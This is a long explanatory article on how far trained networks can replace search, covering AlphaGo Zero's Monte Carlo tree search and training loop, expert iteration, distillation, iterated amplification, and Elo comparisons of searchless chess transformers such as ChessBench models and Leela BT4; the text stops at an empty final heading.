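# How much search can a trained network replace? Training compute and test-time compute in board games and reasoning models

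## What does it mean to train search into a network?

A program that plays a board game or answers questions can do some of its computing in advance, while engineers train it on millions of examples, and some after it receives a position or a question. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is the number used to produce one move or one answer. Each can partly replace the other. A weakly trained program can compensate by examining many continuations before it chooses a move, while a heavily trained one can play well with fewer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as "roughly substitutable" for hard reasoning tasks in language models. Board games are well suited to testing how closely one can substitute for the other, because the rules are exact, strength is easy to measure, and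 researchers can switch the search on and off.

The standard example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017. Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. AlphaGo Zero can choose its moves in two ways.

A Go program can choose a move in a quick way or a slow way. The quick way takes one forward pass, which is a single run of a neural network from input to output through a fixed number of layers. The input is the current position and the seven before it, the output includes a probability for every possible move, and the program plays the most probable one. The slow way is a search, which runs the same network on many positions that could arise from the current one and plays the move it tried most often. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser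 and colleagues) used 1,600 of these trials per move, which took about 0.4 seconds, in the games from which the program learned. The slow way usually finds a much stronger move. Training search into a network means adjusting the network until the quick way gives the move that the slow way would have given.

AlphaGo Zero's network has two outputs. The first is the list of 362 move probabilities, including one for passing. The second is a number that estimates who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. A network that produces the first kind of output is called a policy network, and one that produces the second is called a value network. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used two separate networks. AlphaGo Zero has one network with a shared trunk and two small branches at the end, but people still refer to its policy network and value network.

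A program can choose moves from either output without building a tree, which is called searchless play. Using the policy output takes one forward pass. Using the value output takes one pass per legal move, because the program tries each move on a copy of the board, evaluates the resulting position and keeps the best move. In Go this can take 361 evaluations. A player that uses the value output therefore looks one move ahead and may do a few hundred times as much computation as one that uses the policy output, so a claim about "the network without search" is hard to interpret without knowing which output chose the moves.

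### One simulation, step by step

A Go program can't examine every continuation of a game, because there are up to 361 moves at each turn and games can run to 300 turns. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead builds a small, very lopsided tree of continuations, one position at a time. The policy network keeps the tree narrow by giving most legal moves a probability near zero. The value network keeps it shallow by estimating the outcome of an unfinished game, so the program doesn't have to play it out. Older programs finished each trial game with fast, more or less random moves (a rollout) and counted the wins, but AlphaGo Zero dropped rollouts.

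The current position is the root of the tree. For each move *a* from a position in the tree, the program stores three numbers: P(a), the probability from the policy network; N(a), the number of trials so far that included the move; and Q(a), the average value of the positions those trials reached. Each trial is called a simulation (game programmers also count in "nodes") and has four steps.

Selection comes first. Starting at the root, the program follows at each position the move with the highest score

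Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

where N is the number of trials through all the moves of that position together and c is a constant. The Q part rewards moves that have turned out well. The rest is a bonus for moves that have a high probability but few visits, and it shrinks as the visits add up. This rule goes by the name PUCT. Early in a search the network's probabilities dominate the score, and later the averages do.

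The path eventually reaches a position that the program has not evaluated yet. In the expansion step, the program adds this position to the tree as a new leaf. It then evaluates the leaf with one forward pass, which gives a value for the position and probabilities for the moves from it. In the last step, the backup, the program follows the path back to the root, adds one to each move's count and updates each move's average with the new value. The value changes sign at every level because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

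An invented example shows how this can overturn the network's first choice. The network assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the three legal moves, A, B and C, and c is 1. Without search, the program plays A. The position after A has a value of +0.2 for the program, but the opponent has a strong reply that lowers it to −0.6. Every position the search reaches through B has a value of +0.2. An untried move has Q = 0, and ties go to the more probable move. The scores at the root before each simulation are as follows.

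| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move followed | Value found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.100 | A | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.424 | 0.141 | B | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0.146 | 0.460 | 0.173 | B | +0.2 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.200 | B | +0.2 |
| 6 | 0.247 | 0.368 | 0.224 | B | +0.2 |
| 7 | 0.290 | 0.347 | 0.245 | B | +0.2 |
| 8 | 0.329 | 0.332 | 0.265 | B | +0.2 |

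The second simulation reaches the opponent's reply, which lowers the average for A to −0.2, and the next six simulations all go through B. The final visit counts are 2 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C, so the program plays B, the move with the most visits. A ninth simulation would go back to A, whose bonus has grown (0.366 against 0.321 for B). Because the network's probabilities guide the search, a good move with a low probability can go unvisited for a long time, as C does here. AlphaGo Zero counters this in its training games by mixing random noise into the probabilities at the root.

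Search is not guaranteed to improve on the network. Every Q is an average of the value network's estimates, so bad estimates make Q unreliable. On the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Eric Jang*), Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, described one way search can lead to worse moves. If the programs resign most lost games early, the training data contains few finished positions, so the value network becomes unreliable there and the search pulls a good policy towards worse moves. Too few simulations can have the same effect by chance. Jang described the idea that search beats the raw policy as a heuristic, though one that works in practice.

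### The AlphaGo Zero training loop

In the example, the network's probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search divided its visits in the proportions 0.25, 0.75 and 0. AlphaGo Zero's training uses these visit proportions as the target for the policy network's probabilities.

Training starts from random weights, with no human games at all. The program plays against itself, with a search of 1,600 simulations at every move. For the first 30 moves of a game it draws its move at random in proportion to the visits, so that the games differ from one another, and after that it takes the most visited move. For each position it stores the visit shares π and, once the game is over, the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Meanwhile a separate process draws positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the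 loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

in which v and p are the network's value and its move probabilities for the position, and the sum runs over all moves. The squared term is large when the network has the wrong winner. The sum, a cross-entropy, is smallest when the probabilities equal the visit shares. The last term keeps the weights small to prevent overfitting, and its c is a constant of its own, 0.0001, unrelated to the one in PUCT.

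With the invented numbers and natural logarithms, the cross-entropy is 1.03, and it would fall to 0.56 if the network matched the visit shares exactly. If the network valued the position at +0.1 and the player went on to win, the squared term would add 0.81. Training adjusts the shared trunk to reduce both terms at once.

The adjusted network then guides the next round of searches. Because these start from better probabilities, they produce better visit shares, which become the next targets. Silver and colleagues let a new version generate the training games only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against the current one. Their first run produced 4.9 million games in about three days, and a second, with a network twice as deep, produced 29 million in forty days.

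For each position, the training data contains a few hundred visit shares, but not the search tree or the lines that the search followed to arrive at them. The network has to predict those shares within a fixed number of layers, about 40 in sequence for the smaller network and about 80 for the larger one, however complicated the position. Silver and colleagues describe this as projecting the much stronger search policy "back into the function space of the neural network". A projection keeps only what the target space can represent. The value target comes from the results of finished games, which are decided by the rules, so the training loop also depends on something outside its own estimates.

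### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed the same loop in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They called it expert iteration and tried it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Their first version, which used only policy networks, came out after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before that paper was published. They estimated that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation in training as their system did.

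The terms "expert" and "apprentice" are useful because they don't depend on the game. The expert is a slow player, here a tree search, and the apprentice is a fast one, here a network. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions, and the expert computes a target for each position. A new apprentice learns to predict these targets and then goes into the search to make a new expert. The method was modeled on the psychological theory that people have a fast, intuitive mode of thought and a slow, deliberate one, and that study with the slow mode gradually improves the fast one.

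Like DeepMind, Anthony and colleagues trained the network on the share of search visits each move received, not just on the move the search picked. When two moves are nearly equal, the visits split between them and confusing the two brings only a small penalty, so training puts more weight on positions where the choice matters. The apprentice also has to guide later searches, which need sensible probabilities for moves that the current expert would never play.

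According to Anthony and colleagues, how fast the loop improves depends on how much stronger the expert is than the apprentice it is built on, and on how closely the next apprentice matches that expert. The gap between expert and apprentice limits how much a round can gain, and the closeness of the match determines how much of that gain the next apprentice keeps. They also found that later apprentices comfortably beat experts from earlier in training. Beating the searches that taught it is different from beating a search that uses the current network, so a network can do the first and still lose badly to the second.

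### Measuring strength and cost

Such comparisons come in Elo points, after the rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess. A player with a lead of D points has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 100 points means 64 per cent, 200 points mean 76 per cent, and 400 points mean 91 per cent, or odds of 10 to 1. (The AlphaGo Zero paper prints the formula with *e* in place of 10, which would make 200 points worth only 62 per cent. Its own gloss, 75 per cent for 200 points, fits base ten.) Only differences have a meaning, and only among players who have met each other or common opponents. Ratings from a program's games against its own relatives also tend to run high, and for that reason Silver and colleagues anchored their scale to AlphaGo's matches against human professionals.

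Training search into a network can save computation through amortization, which means doing work once, in training, that a program would otherwise repeat for every question. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, describes a family of problems, one for each context x, where the solution is the y that minimises some function f(y; x). An ordinary solver works through every problem from scratch. A fully amortized model learns the map from x to the solution and answers without using f, whereas a semi-amortized model still uses f, usually over several rounds. In Go, the context is the position and the solution is the best move. The policy network alone is fully amortized, and MCTS with a network inside it is closer to semi-amortized, since it still applies the rules and evaluates new positions as it goes. In one of Amos's examples, a model that learns to compress images of handwritten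 digits, the learned component handles a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

According to Amos, full amortization tends to work best where solutions are predictable, and the methods usually assume that the solution changes smoothly with the context. In Go, a single extra stone can turn the best move into a blunder, so it is not obvious that amortization should work so well there. Jang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a player often needs only a coarse quantity, such as who is ahead, which can be predictable even when the exact course of the game is not. He still found it remarkable that a ten-layer network, which can take only ten sequential steps, comes close to the result of such a deep search. Neither Amos's point nor Jang's establishes how close the network comes.

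Training takes a great deal of computation. If a game lasts about 200 moves, 4.9 million games with 1,600 simulations per move require searching about a billion moves, or some 1.6 trillion network evaluations, not counting weight updates. If the only purpose were to save search, the network would have to replace the search on about a billion moves to save as much computation as its training used. A program with millions of users could conceivably reach that number, but a single match would fall far short. This calculation somewhat understates the benefit of training, which also makes the search itself stronger.

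Writers on language models have adopted the vocabulary of amortization. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) treats a short correct answer from a well-trained model as amortized inference, and test-time compute as un-amortized inference, which has to be repeated for every query from every user.

Amortization concerns when computation is done. Distillation can shift computation from test time to training by teaching a fast model to reproduce the outputs of a slower or larger system. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) traces the idea to work by Bucilua and colleagues in 2006 and Hinton and colleagues in 2015, in which a small model learned from a strong teacher. In language models, the teacher often writes out long reasoning before it answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the more compute-intensive model as exploring and verifying, and the distilled model as executing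 quickly. Training a policy network on visit shares is also distillation, except that the teacher is the same network combined with search. Amplification does the reverse, making a stronger system out of many calls to a weaker model, either by search or by dividing a question into parts.

### Iterated amplification

AlphaGo Zero alternates between amplifying its network by search and distilling the result back into the network. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, proposed using the same alternation far outside games. His scheme has a weak model A, an amplification step that calls A many times to reach a better decision than a single call would give, and a distillation step that trains A to produce that decision directly. In AlphaGo Zero, A is the policy and value outputs together, the amplification step is MCTS (with the final result of the game), and the distillation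 step is training on the output of the search. As A improves, the amplified system improves with it, and A "chases this moving target". Instead of using tree search, a question-answering model could break a question into pieces, answer each piece separately and combine the answers.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) develops this idea under the name iterated amplification. A human H receives a question, poses a series of subquestions to copies of a model X, and composes an answer from the replies. The team of human and copies is written Amplifyᴴ(X), and X is trained to predict its answers. At first X is useless and the human does everything. As X learns to answer easy questions, the team can answer somewhat harder ones, which X then learns to answer too. The main difference from expert iteration is that there is no external objective,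 such as the rule that decides who has won a game of Go. Instead, the way the human divides questions and combines replies implicitly defines a good answer. The method is intended for tasks such as economic policy, which nobody can demonstrate or grade well enough to train a machine on. Training on an easier substitute measure may produce a system that does well on the measure but serves people badly. If all goes well, the final X approximates the work of an exponentially large team of copies of H, using only the compute of a single fast model.

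That outcome depends on the distillation step. If the copy keeps most of what the amplified system gained, each round starts with a stronger network, and users can do without the slow system. If the copy loses too much, progress stalls, or users still have to run the slow system for every question. Ideally, the loop would end at a fixed point, where further search no longer changes the network's probabilities and the network chooses moves as well without search as with it. AlphaGo Zero did not reach that point, since its finished network played far worse without search. How close does a fast model come to the slow system it imitates, and how much training does it take to bring it closer?

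## How strong are game-playing networks with the search switched off?

The first measurements come from Go. Around 2015, the networks that played Go without search were convolutional networks, in which each layer combines every point of the board with its neighbours. Researchers trained them only to predict human moves, and the networks usually lost to programs that searched. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that the best earlier results were wins in 11 per cent of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, and 12 per cent against the slightly weaker Fuego.

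The original AlphaGo's policy network, which had 13 layers, was trained in two stages. In the first, it learned from about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs on KGS, an online Go server. It then predicted the human move in 57 per cent of new positions, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier system. In the second stage, it played against earlier versions of itself for a day and learned only from wins and losses. It then beat the first-stage network in more than 80 per cent of games. Without any search, it also won 85 per cent of games against the Go program Pachi, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. Pachi's simulations were rollouts that used no neural network and took little compute, so its 100,000 are not comparable with AlphaGo Zero's 1,600.

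The network did much worse against AlphaGo with search. In a tournament with five seconds per move, the first-stage policy network alone was rated 1,517, while AlphaGo on a single machine was rated 2,890.

In 2017, Silver and colleagues ran a similar tournament for AlphaGo Zero. Each program that used search again had five seconds per move, but the programs ran on very different hardware, including TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks. The raw network was the larger of the two AlphaGo Zero networks, after forty days of training, and it played the move it gave the highest probability.

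| Player | Known for | Hardware | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | learning without human games | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | beating top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | beating Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | beating the European champion Fan Hui, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
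| AlphaGo Zero, raw network | one forward pass per move | not given | 3,055 |

At the speed of the training games, where 1,600 simulations took 0.4 seconds, five seconds would allow about 20,000 simulations.

The raw network is only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which gives it an expected score of 37 per cent. One forward pass in 2017 therefore played nearly as well as five seconds of search on 176 graphics processors had two years earlier. The professional Fan Hui was rated 2,908 when DeepMind submitted the first AlphaGo paper, which would make the raw network a slight favourite against him. That inference is indirect, because the raw network's rating comes from games against programs.

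Between the two papers, the raw network gained about 1,540 points and the searching program on one machine gained about 2,300. Better training thus helped the searching program more than the raw network, and the gap between them grew from 1,373 points to 2,130.

### What a gap of 2,130 points means

By the Elo formula, a player who is 2,130 points behind has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(2130/400)) ≈ 1 / 211,000

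or about one win in 211,000 games. Nobody could sensibly measure this with direct matches. If AlphaGo Zero makes 100 moves in a game and takes five seconds over each, 211,000 games would occupy its machine for more than three years, and would produce about one win for the raw network.

The figure comes instead from BayesElo, a program that finds the ratings that best fit all of a tournament's results at once. Most of the information comes from pairs of players close enough in strength for both to win some games. Because rating differences add up, odds multiply, and a chain of intermediate opponents can connect two players even if one would almost never beat the other. One chain through the 2017 tournament looks like this.

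| Pair | Difference | Implied odds |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan over the raw network | 89 | 1.7 to 1 |
| AlphaGo Lee over AlphaGo Fan | 595 | 31 to 1 |
| AlphaGo Master over AlphaGo Lee | 1,119 | 627 to 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero over AlphaGo Master | 327 | 6.6 to 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero over the raw network | 2,130 | 211,000 to 1 |

A separate match supports the rating gap between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. With two hours of thinking time each, Zero won 89 of 100 games, close to the 87 that the gap predicts. The gap between Master and AlphaGo Lee is so large that Lee would probably not win a single game in a 100-game match.

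Multiplying the odds also assumes that strength is a single quantity, so that results against one opponent predict results against another. The 2016 tournament shows that this assumption can fail for a player without search. The policy network's rating was 219 points above Pachi's (with Pachi running 400,000 simulations per move this time), which predicts a score of 78 per cent, but the network won only 55 per cent of their games. Against Fuego it won 65 per cent, although the ratings predict 89 per cent. The reason may be that even a weak search exploits tactical oversights that a stronger but similar network would miss. The network lost every game against the full AlphaGo. The ratings imply that it would win about 1 in 2,700, but they played so few games that the 95 per cent interval for its winning rate extends to 19 per cent.

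The figure of 1 in 211,000 is therefore better read as a restatement of the 2,130-point gap than as a forecast of how often the raw network would win. An error of a few hundred points in the chain would change the odds by a factor of about ten, but the raw network would still have almost no chance.

### AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess and shogi as well as Go. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source project that recreated the method for chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) entered both programs in a tournament, each in three forms: with only the policy output, with only the value output, and with a search of 400 simulations per move. Every pair of players played 400 games, starting from a range of standard openings so that the games would differ. The ratings have margins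 of error of 16 to 25 points.

| Network | Policy only | Value only | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (T82) | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Forward passes per move | 1 | about 30 | up to about 400 |

Choosing a move with the value output takes one forward pass per legal move, about 30 in an average chess position, so the "value only" column shows results with a search one move deep.

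That shallow search adds 215 Elo points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela, roughly a third and a fifth of the 693 and 566 points that the 400 simulations add to the policy output. Against the same program with search, AlphaZero's policy output alone would be expected to score about 2 per cent, and Leela's about 4 per cent. The value outputs are 478 and 440 points weaker than the programs with search, which corresponds to expected scores of 6 and 7 per cent.

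In chess, as in Go, a newer network without search is nearly as strong as an older one with search. Leela choosing moves by its value output alone is 52 Elo points behind AlphaZero with 400 simulations, which gives it an expected score of 43 per cent, and it uses less than a tenth as many forward passes. It is still much weaker than Leela with search.

These gaps are much smaller than the 2,130 points in Go, but the difference doesn't mean that chess is easier to play without search. The search in Go could run perhaps fifty times as many simulations, and a larger search in chess would have widened the gap. Chess also produces many draws, which pull scores towards one half and compress rating differences.

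It is not certain whether the Leela figures describe a convolutional network or a transformer. Ruoss and colleagues call T82 a convolutional network with 768 filters and 15 blocks. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a 2025 study of how Leela chooses moves, describes T82-768x15x24h as a transformer with 15 layers, 768 numbers per square and 24 attention heads. The matching 768 and 15 suggest that both describe the same network and that one description is wrong. Ruoss and colleagues may well have made the mistake, since they wrote that Leela's developers had not published the architecture at the time.

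### Open networks since 2024

Leela's developers moved from convolutional networks to transformers, the kind of network behind language models. In a convolutional network, information takes at least seven steps to travel from one corner of the chessboard to the opposite one, while in a transformer any two squares can exchange information within one layer. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) puts the raw policy of BT4, then the project's strongest transformer, nearly 300 Elo points above that of T78, its strongest convolutional network. BT4 has fewer parameters and uses less computation, so the gain came from a better design rather than a larger network.

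Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) compares BT4 with DeepMind's searchless transformers, which Ruoss and colleagues trained to predict the evaluations of Stockfish, a leading search-based chess engine. BT4 solved more chess puzzles with its policy output than DeepMind's best model did by evaluating every legal move. According to the same comparison, playing from the value output typically raises puzzle performance by about another 150 Elo points.

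Puzzle accuracy is an unreliable guide to strength in whole games, however. In the DeepMind tournament, Leela's T82 policy and the largest DeepMind transformer had nearly equal ratings, 2,292 and 2,299, although they solved 88.6 and 95.4 per cent of the puzzles. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained BT4 directly on puzzle solutions. Its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent, but it became worse at handling the positions that arise in its own games, and its playing strength fell by 258 points.

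Miłosz and colleagues give BT4 a rating of 2,374, with a margin of 37 points, when it uses a single forward pass per move. They took this figure from *Chessformer* (2026), a paper on the transformer design that Leela uses. The rating is 82 points above that of T82's policy in the DeepMind tournament, but a difference that small between separate sets of games is weak evidence of progress. *Chessformer* also reports that Leela, using one of these transformers with search switched on, won several elite computer tournaments against fields that included Stockfish.

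These networks are designed to help a search, and one that plays better alone can be worse at that job. In 2016 Silver and colleagues tested a wider policy network that averaged its output over eight rotations and reflections of the board. When both networks played without search, it won 69 per cent of games against AlphaGo's standard policy network. When each guided a search, it won only 5 per cent, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 5, so the search could examine far fewer positions.

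BT4's training creates a similar mismatch. Its policy learned to predict how a search distributes its visits, which is not quite the same as choosing the best move for a player who will never search. It also learned from positions in games between searching players, whereas a player without search makes different mistakes and reaches different positions. Miłosz and colleagues tried to remove both problems by having BT4 play against itself without search and rewarding it for the results. After 2,000 training steps, the best version had gained 16.6 points, with a margin of 8.3, and they caution that choosing the best of many versions exaggerates the gain. A longer run might achieve more, but so far there is little sign that different training would make BT4 much stronger without search.

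KataGo, the best-known open Go program, can also play from its policy output alone. Its strength in this mode would be hard to place on the same scale as AlphaGo Zero's 3,055, because DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero. The only players from that tournament available to outsiders are old programs such as Crazy Stone and Pachi, which are more than 1,100 points below AlphaGo Zero's raw network. A modern network would beat them in almost every game, so the results would be a poor measure of how much stronger it is.

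### Rating pools and the "grandmaster" claim

Elo ratings are relative, so ratings from two pools of opponents are comparable only if enough players compete in both. On Lichess, a free chess website, the largest DeepMind transformer reached 2,895 in blitz games (a few minutes per player) against humans, but only 2,299 against bots. If both ratings were on one scale, a player with the higher rating would be expected to score 97 per cent against a player with the lower one, yet both ratings belong to the same program.

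Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the transformer's lower rating against bots than against humans. Humans tend to resign lost positions, but bots play on, and the transformer sometimes switches between winning plans without finishing the game. Most humans on Lichess rarely play bots, so ratings in the two pools may not be comparable. The transformer also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more reliably than humans do in a fast game. The researchers did not test how much each explanation contributes. A mismatch between the rating scales would be a measurement problem rather than a weakness of searchless play, as the tactical mistakes would be.

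Engine ratings don't agree perfectly with one another either. Ruoss and colleagues set the scale of their tournament so that the largest transformer's rating equaled its Lichess rating against bots. Leela with 400 simulations was rated 2,858 in the tournament but 2,620 against Lichess bots, while its policy output without search was rated 2,292 and 2,224. Search therefore added 566 points in the tournament and 396 on Lichess, so its measured benefit depended on the opponents.

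Ruoss and colleagues described their transformer as playing at grandmaster level on the basis of its 2,895 rating, though they noted that the claim holds only against human opponents. Commenters in a LessWrong discussion, *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, disputed both the label and the idea that DeepMind had gone furthest without search. One pointed out that Leela's developers had regularly claimed grandmaster strength for their own policy networks. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4 as grandmaster-level, and its evidence from play against people is a 5–0 result against one player rated above 2,100.

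Five wins are too few to establish grandmaster strength. The grandmaster title requires, among other things, a rating of 2,500 from the International Chess Federation. If we treat the expected score as the chance of winning, a player with that rating would beat a 2,100-rated opponent five times in a row about 62 per cent of the time. A player rated 2,300 would do so about 25 per cent of the time, so a strong master could plausibly have achieved the same result.

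Miłosz and colleagues prefer the word "master" for these networks. They note that online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings for players of equal strength, and that none of the searchless networks has a record at classical time controls, where games last for hours. A human can examine many more continuations in two hours than in three minutes, but a network limited to one forward pass per move gains nothing from the extra time. Blitz therefore favours the network, and a classical match against grandmasters would be a much harder test.

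## Can a strong search be copied into a network by imitation?

AlphaGo Zero and Leela learn from a search that improves along with the network, so it is hard to tell how much of any one search the network has learned. This is easier to measure with a fixed teacher, such as a finished chess engine. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish 16 to score billions of chess moves, trained their searchless transformers to predict the scores, and published the data as ChessBench.

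### The ChessBench experiment

The positions come from 10 million games that people played on Lichess in February 2023. About 530 million of them were distinct, with an average of about 29 legal moves each. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each move and produced 15.3 billion scores, which would have taken a single copy of the engine 24 years.

Stockfish measures an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A standard formula converts x centipawns into a winning chance of

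1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368x))

so a lead of one pawn means 59 per cent and a lead of nine pawns, roughly a queen, means 96 per cent. Ruoss and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 100 per cent into 128 equal bins and trained the network to predict the right bin. The network receives the board as a line of 77 characters, which lists the pieces, the side to move, the castling rights and two move counters, but not the earlier moves of the game.

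They compared three things a network could learn to predict, using small models with 9 million parameters and the positions from one million games. The ratings below are relative to the weakest of the three, with margins of error of 22 to 31 points.

| Prediction target | Forward passes per move | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's score for a move | one per legal move | +492 | +252 |
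| Stockfish's score for a position | one per legal move | +257 | +264 |
| Stockfish's best move | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Scoring every move gives about 30 times as many training examples per game as scoring only the position. When all three models learned from 40 million examples, the model trained on move scores was no longer better than the one trained on position scores. The model that learned only the best move stayed about 250 points behind. Ruoss and colleagues attribute this to its labels, which contain no information about how good the other moves were. They suspect, but did not test, that training on a full distribution over moves would largely close the gap. The other two models also use about 30 times as many forward passes per move, which may account for part of their lead.

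The main models learned move scores from all 10 million games. The two smaller ones have 8 layers and the largest has 16.

| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved (%) | Time per move (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2,025 | 88.9 | 15 |
| Transformer, 136 million | 2,259 | 94.5 | 32 |
| Transformer, 270 million | 2,299 | 95.4 | 57 |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | 2,711 | 99.8 | 1,525 |
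| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | 2,935 | 100.0 | 1,501 |

Memorization can't explain these results, since only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions occur in the training data. Still, the largest model is 412 points below its teacher, for an expected score of about 9 per cent against it. The teacher is itself a handicapped version of Stockfish, because it must divide its time equally among all legal moves, including hopeless ones. With the same total time in a single search, Stockfish is another 224 points stronger. The model's 2,895 rating against humans on Lichess isn't evidence of a smaller gap, because Stockfish never played in that pool.

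The largest model isn't especially fast either. In the same timing test, Leela with 400 simulations took 116 milliseconds per move, twice as long as the 270-million-parameter model, and was 559 points stronger.

Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a transformer can be trained to approximate Stockfish well, but that "perfect distillation is still beyond reach". They leave open whether larger models would be enough. Their models' ratings are not encouraging, since going from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 points, while doubling the number of layers after that added only 40.

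In a self-play chess program built on a small budget, copying the network lost much less strength than copying the search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) rated the final network at 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move and 1,658 with its policy output alone, using the paper's own rating scale. A much smaller network trained to imitate the final one reached 2,873 with the same number of searches. That is a drop of 378 points, compared with 1,593 when the search was removed.

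### Where the bottleneck lies

Imitating a stronger search does not always produce a stronger network. Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish 50, 100, 200 or 500 milliseconds per move and trained a 9-million-parameter model on each set of scores. The models solved 84.0, 85.4, 84.3 and 83.3 per cent of 1,000 puzzles, respectively. The margin of error for 1,000 puzzles is more than two percentage points, so giving Stockfish ten times as long made no measurable difference. At this scale, the model's capacity to learn limited its performance. A larger model trained on more data might still benefit from better scores.

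A transformer might carry out something like the steps of a search in successive layers, which could let a deeper network look further ahead. Ruoss and colleagues tested networks with the same number of parameters but different depths, so the deeper ones were narrower, and found that more layers helped only up to a point.

| Layers | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved (%) | 54.7 | 40.5 | 79.5 | 81.3 | 79.5 |

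The improvement at 8 layers is large, and the differences beyond that are within the margin of error. Nobody has explained why the four-layer network did worse than the two-layer one, but its training run may have gone badly. The experiment suggests that a network needs a certain depth, but not that each additional layer adds more lookahead. The 32-layer network also had narrower layers, which could have cancelled out a benefit from depth.

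The choice of positions mattered far more than the teacher's thinking time. Puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3 to 49.9 per cent when the training data repeated common openings as often as they occur in games, which can be thousands of times. The imitating network also transferred poorly to unfamiliar starting positions. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, the 9-million-parameter model was rated 1,539 against bots, compared with 2,054 in ordinary chess. The two ratings come from different sets of games, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. A search generates continuations from the rules, which are almost the same in both games, but an imitating network depends much more on having seen similar positions.

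### Which failures come from the missing search?

Ruoss and colleagues report three weaknesses in their largest models' play, and only one of them clearly comes from the lack of search.

A chess game can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times. The network can't detect this because its input contains only the current board, and a search with the same input would have the same problem. The researchers added a check that sets a move's winning chance to 50 per cent if the move would make a position occur for the third time. This keeps the player from completing a repetition by mistake, but the player still can't steer away from positions in which the opponent can force one.

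In winning positions, the network sometimes fails to make progress towards checkmate. Any forced checkmate gets a score of 100 per cent, whether it takes two moves or twenty, and the conversion formula puts a lead of more than about 13 pawns in the same top bin. The scores therefore give the network little basis for choosing between winning moves. In one game the 9-million-parameter model could have forced mate in three moves but began a line that takes five. Because the network has no record of its previous plan, it may start another on the next turn, and a longer game leaves more chances for a mistake. The problem comes mainly from the labels, and including the distance to mate in them might have prevented much of it.

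As a workaround, the program played Stockfish's choice whenever its own five best moves all scored above 99 per cent and Stockfish confirmed this. It therefore used some search in its games on Lichess, but only after it had reached a winning position by itself.

The occasional tactical mistakes are a different problem. Strong players who reviewed the games found that most losses to bots came from a single blunder. In one game, the model captured a pawn on the edge of the board with its bishop. The opponent pushed a neighbouring pawn one square, which blocked the bishop's retreat and opened a line for the queen to take it. Looking three moves ahead (its own move, the reply and its next move) would have revealed the problem. In another game, the model gave up a rook for a knight and rated its own position as better, while Stockfish rated the opponent's as better. One move later, the model also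 rated the opponent's position as better. The network could evaluate the resulting position correctly but had not predicted that evaluation one move earlier. A search makes that prediction by evaluating later positions before choosing a move.

Nobody has measured how many of the 412 points each weakness accounts for. The puzzle results suggest that missing game history is not the only cause, because history rarely matters in puzzles and the largest model still fails 4.6 per cent of them, compared with 0.2 per cent for the teacher. Some of those failures may come from the bins. A puzzle counts as solved only if the player finds the listed solution, so a slower mate is marked wrong.

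### What a better design adds

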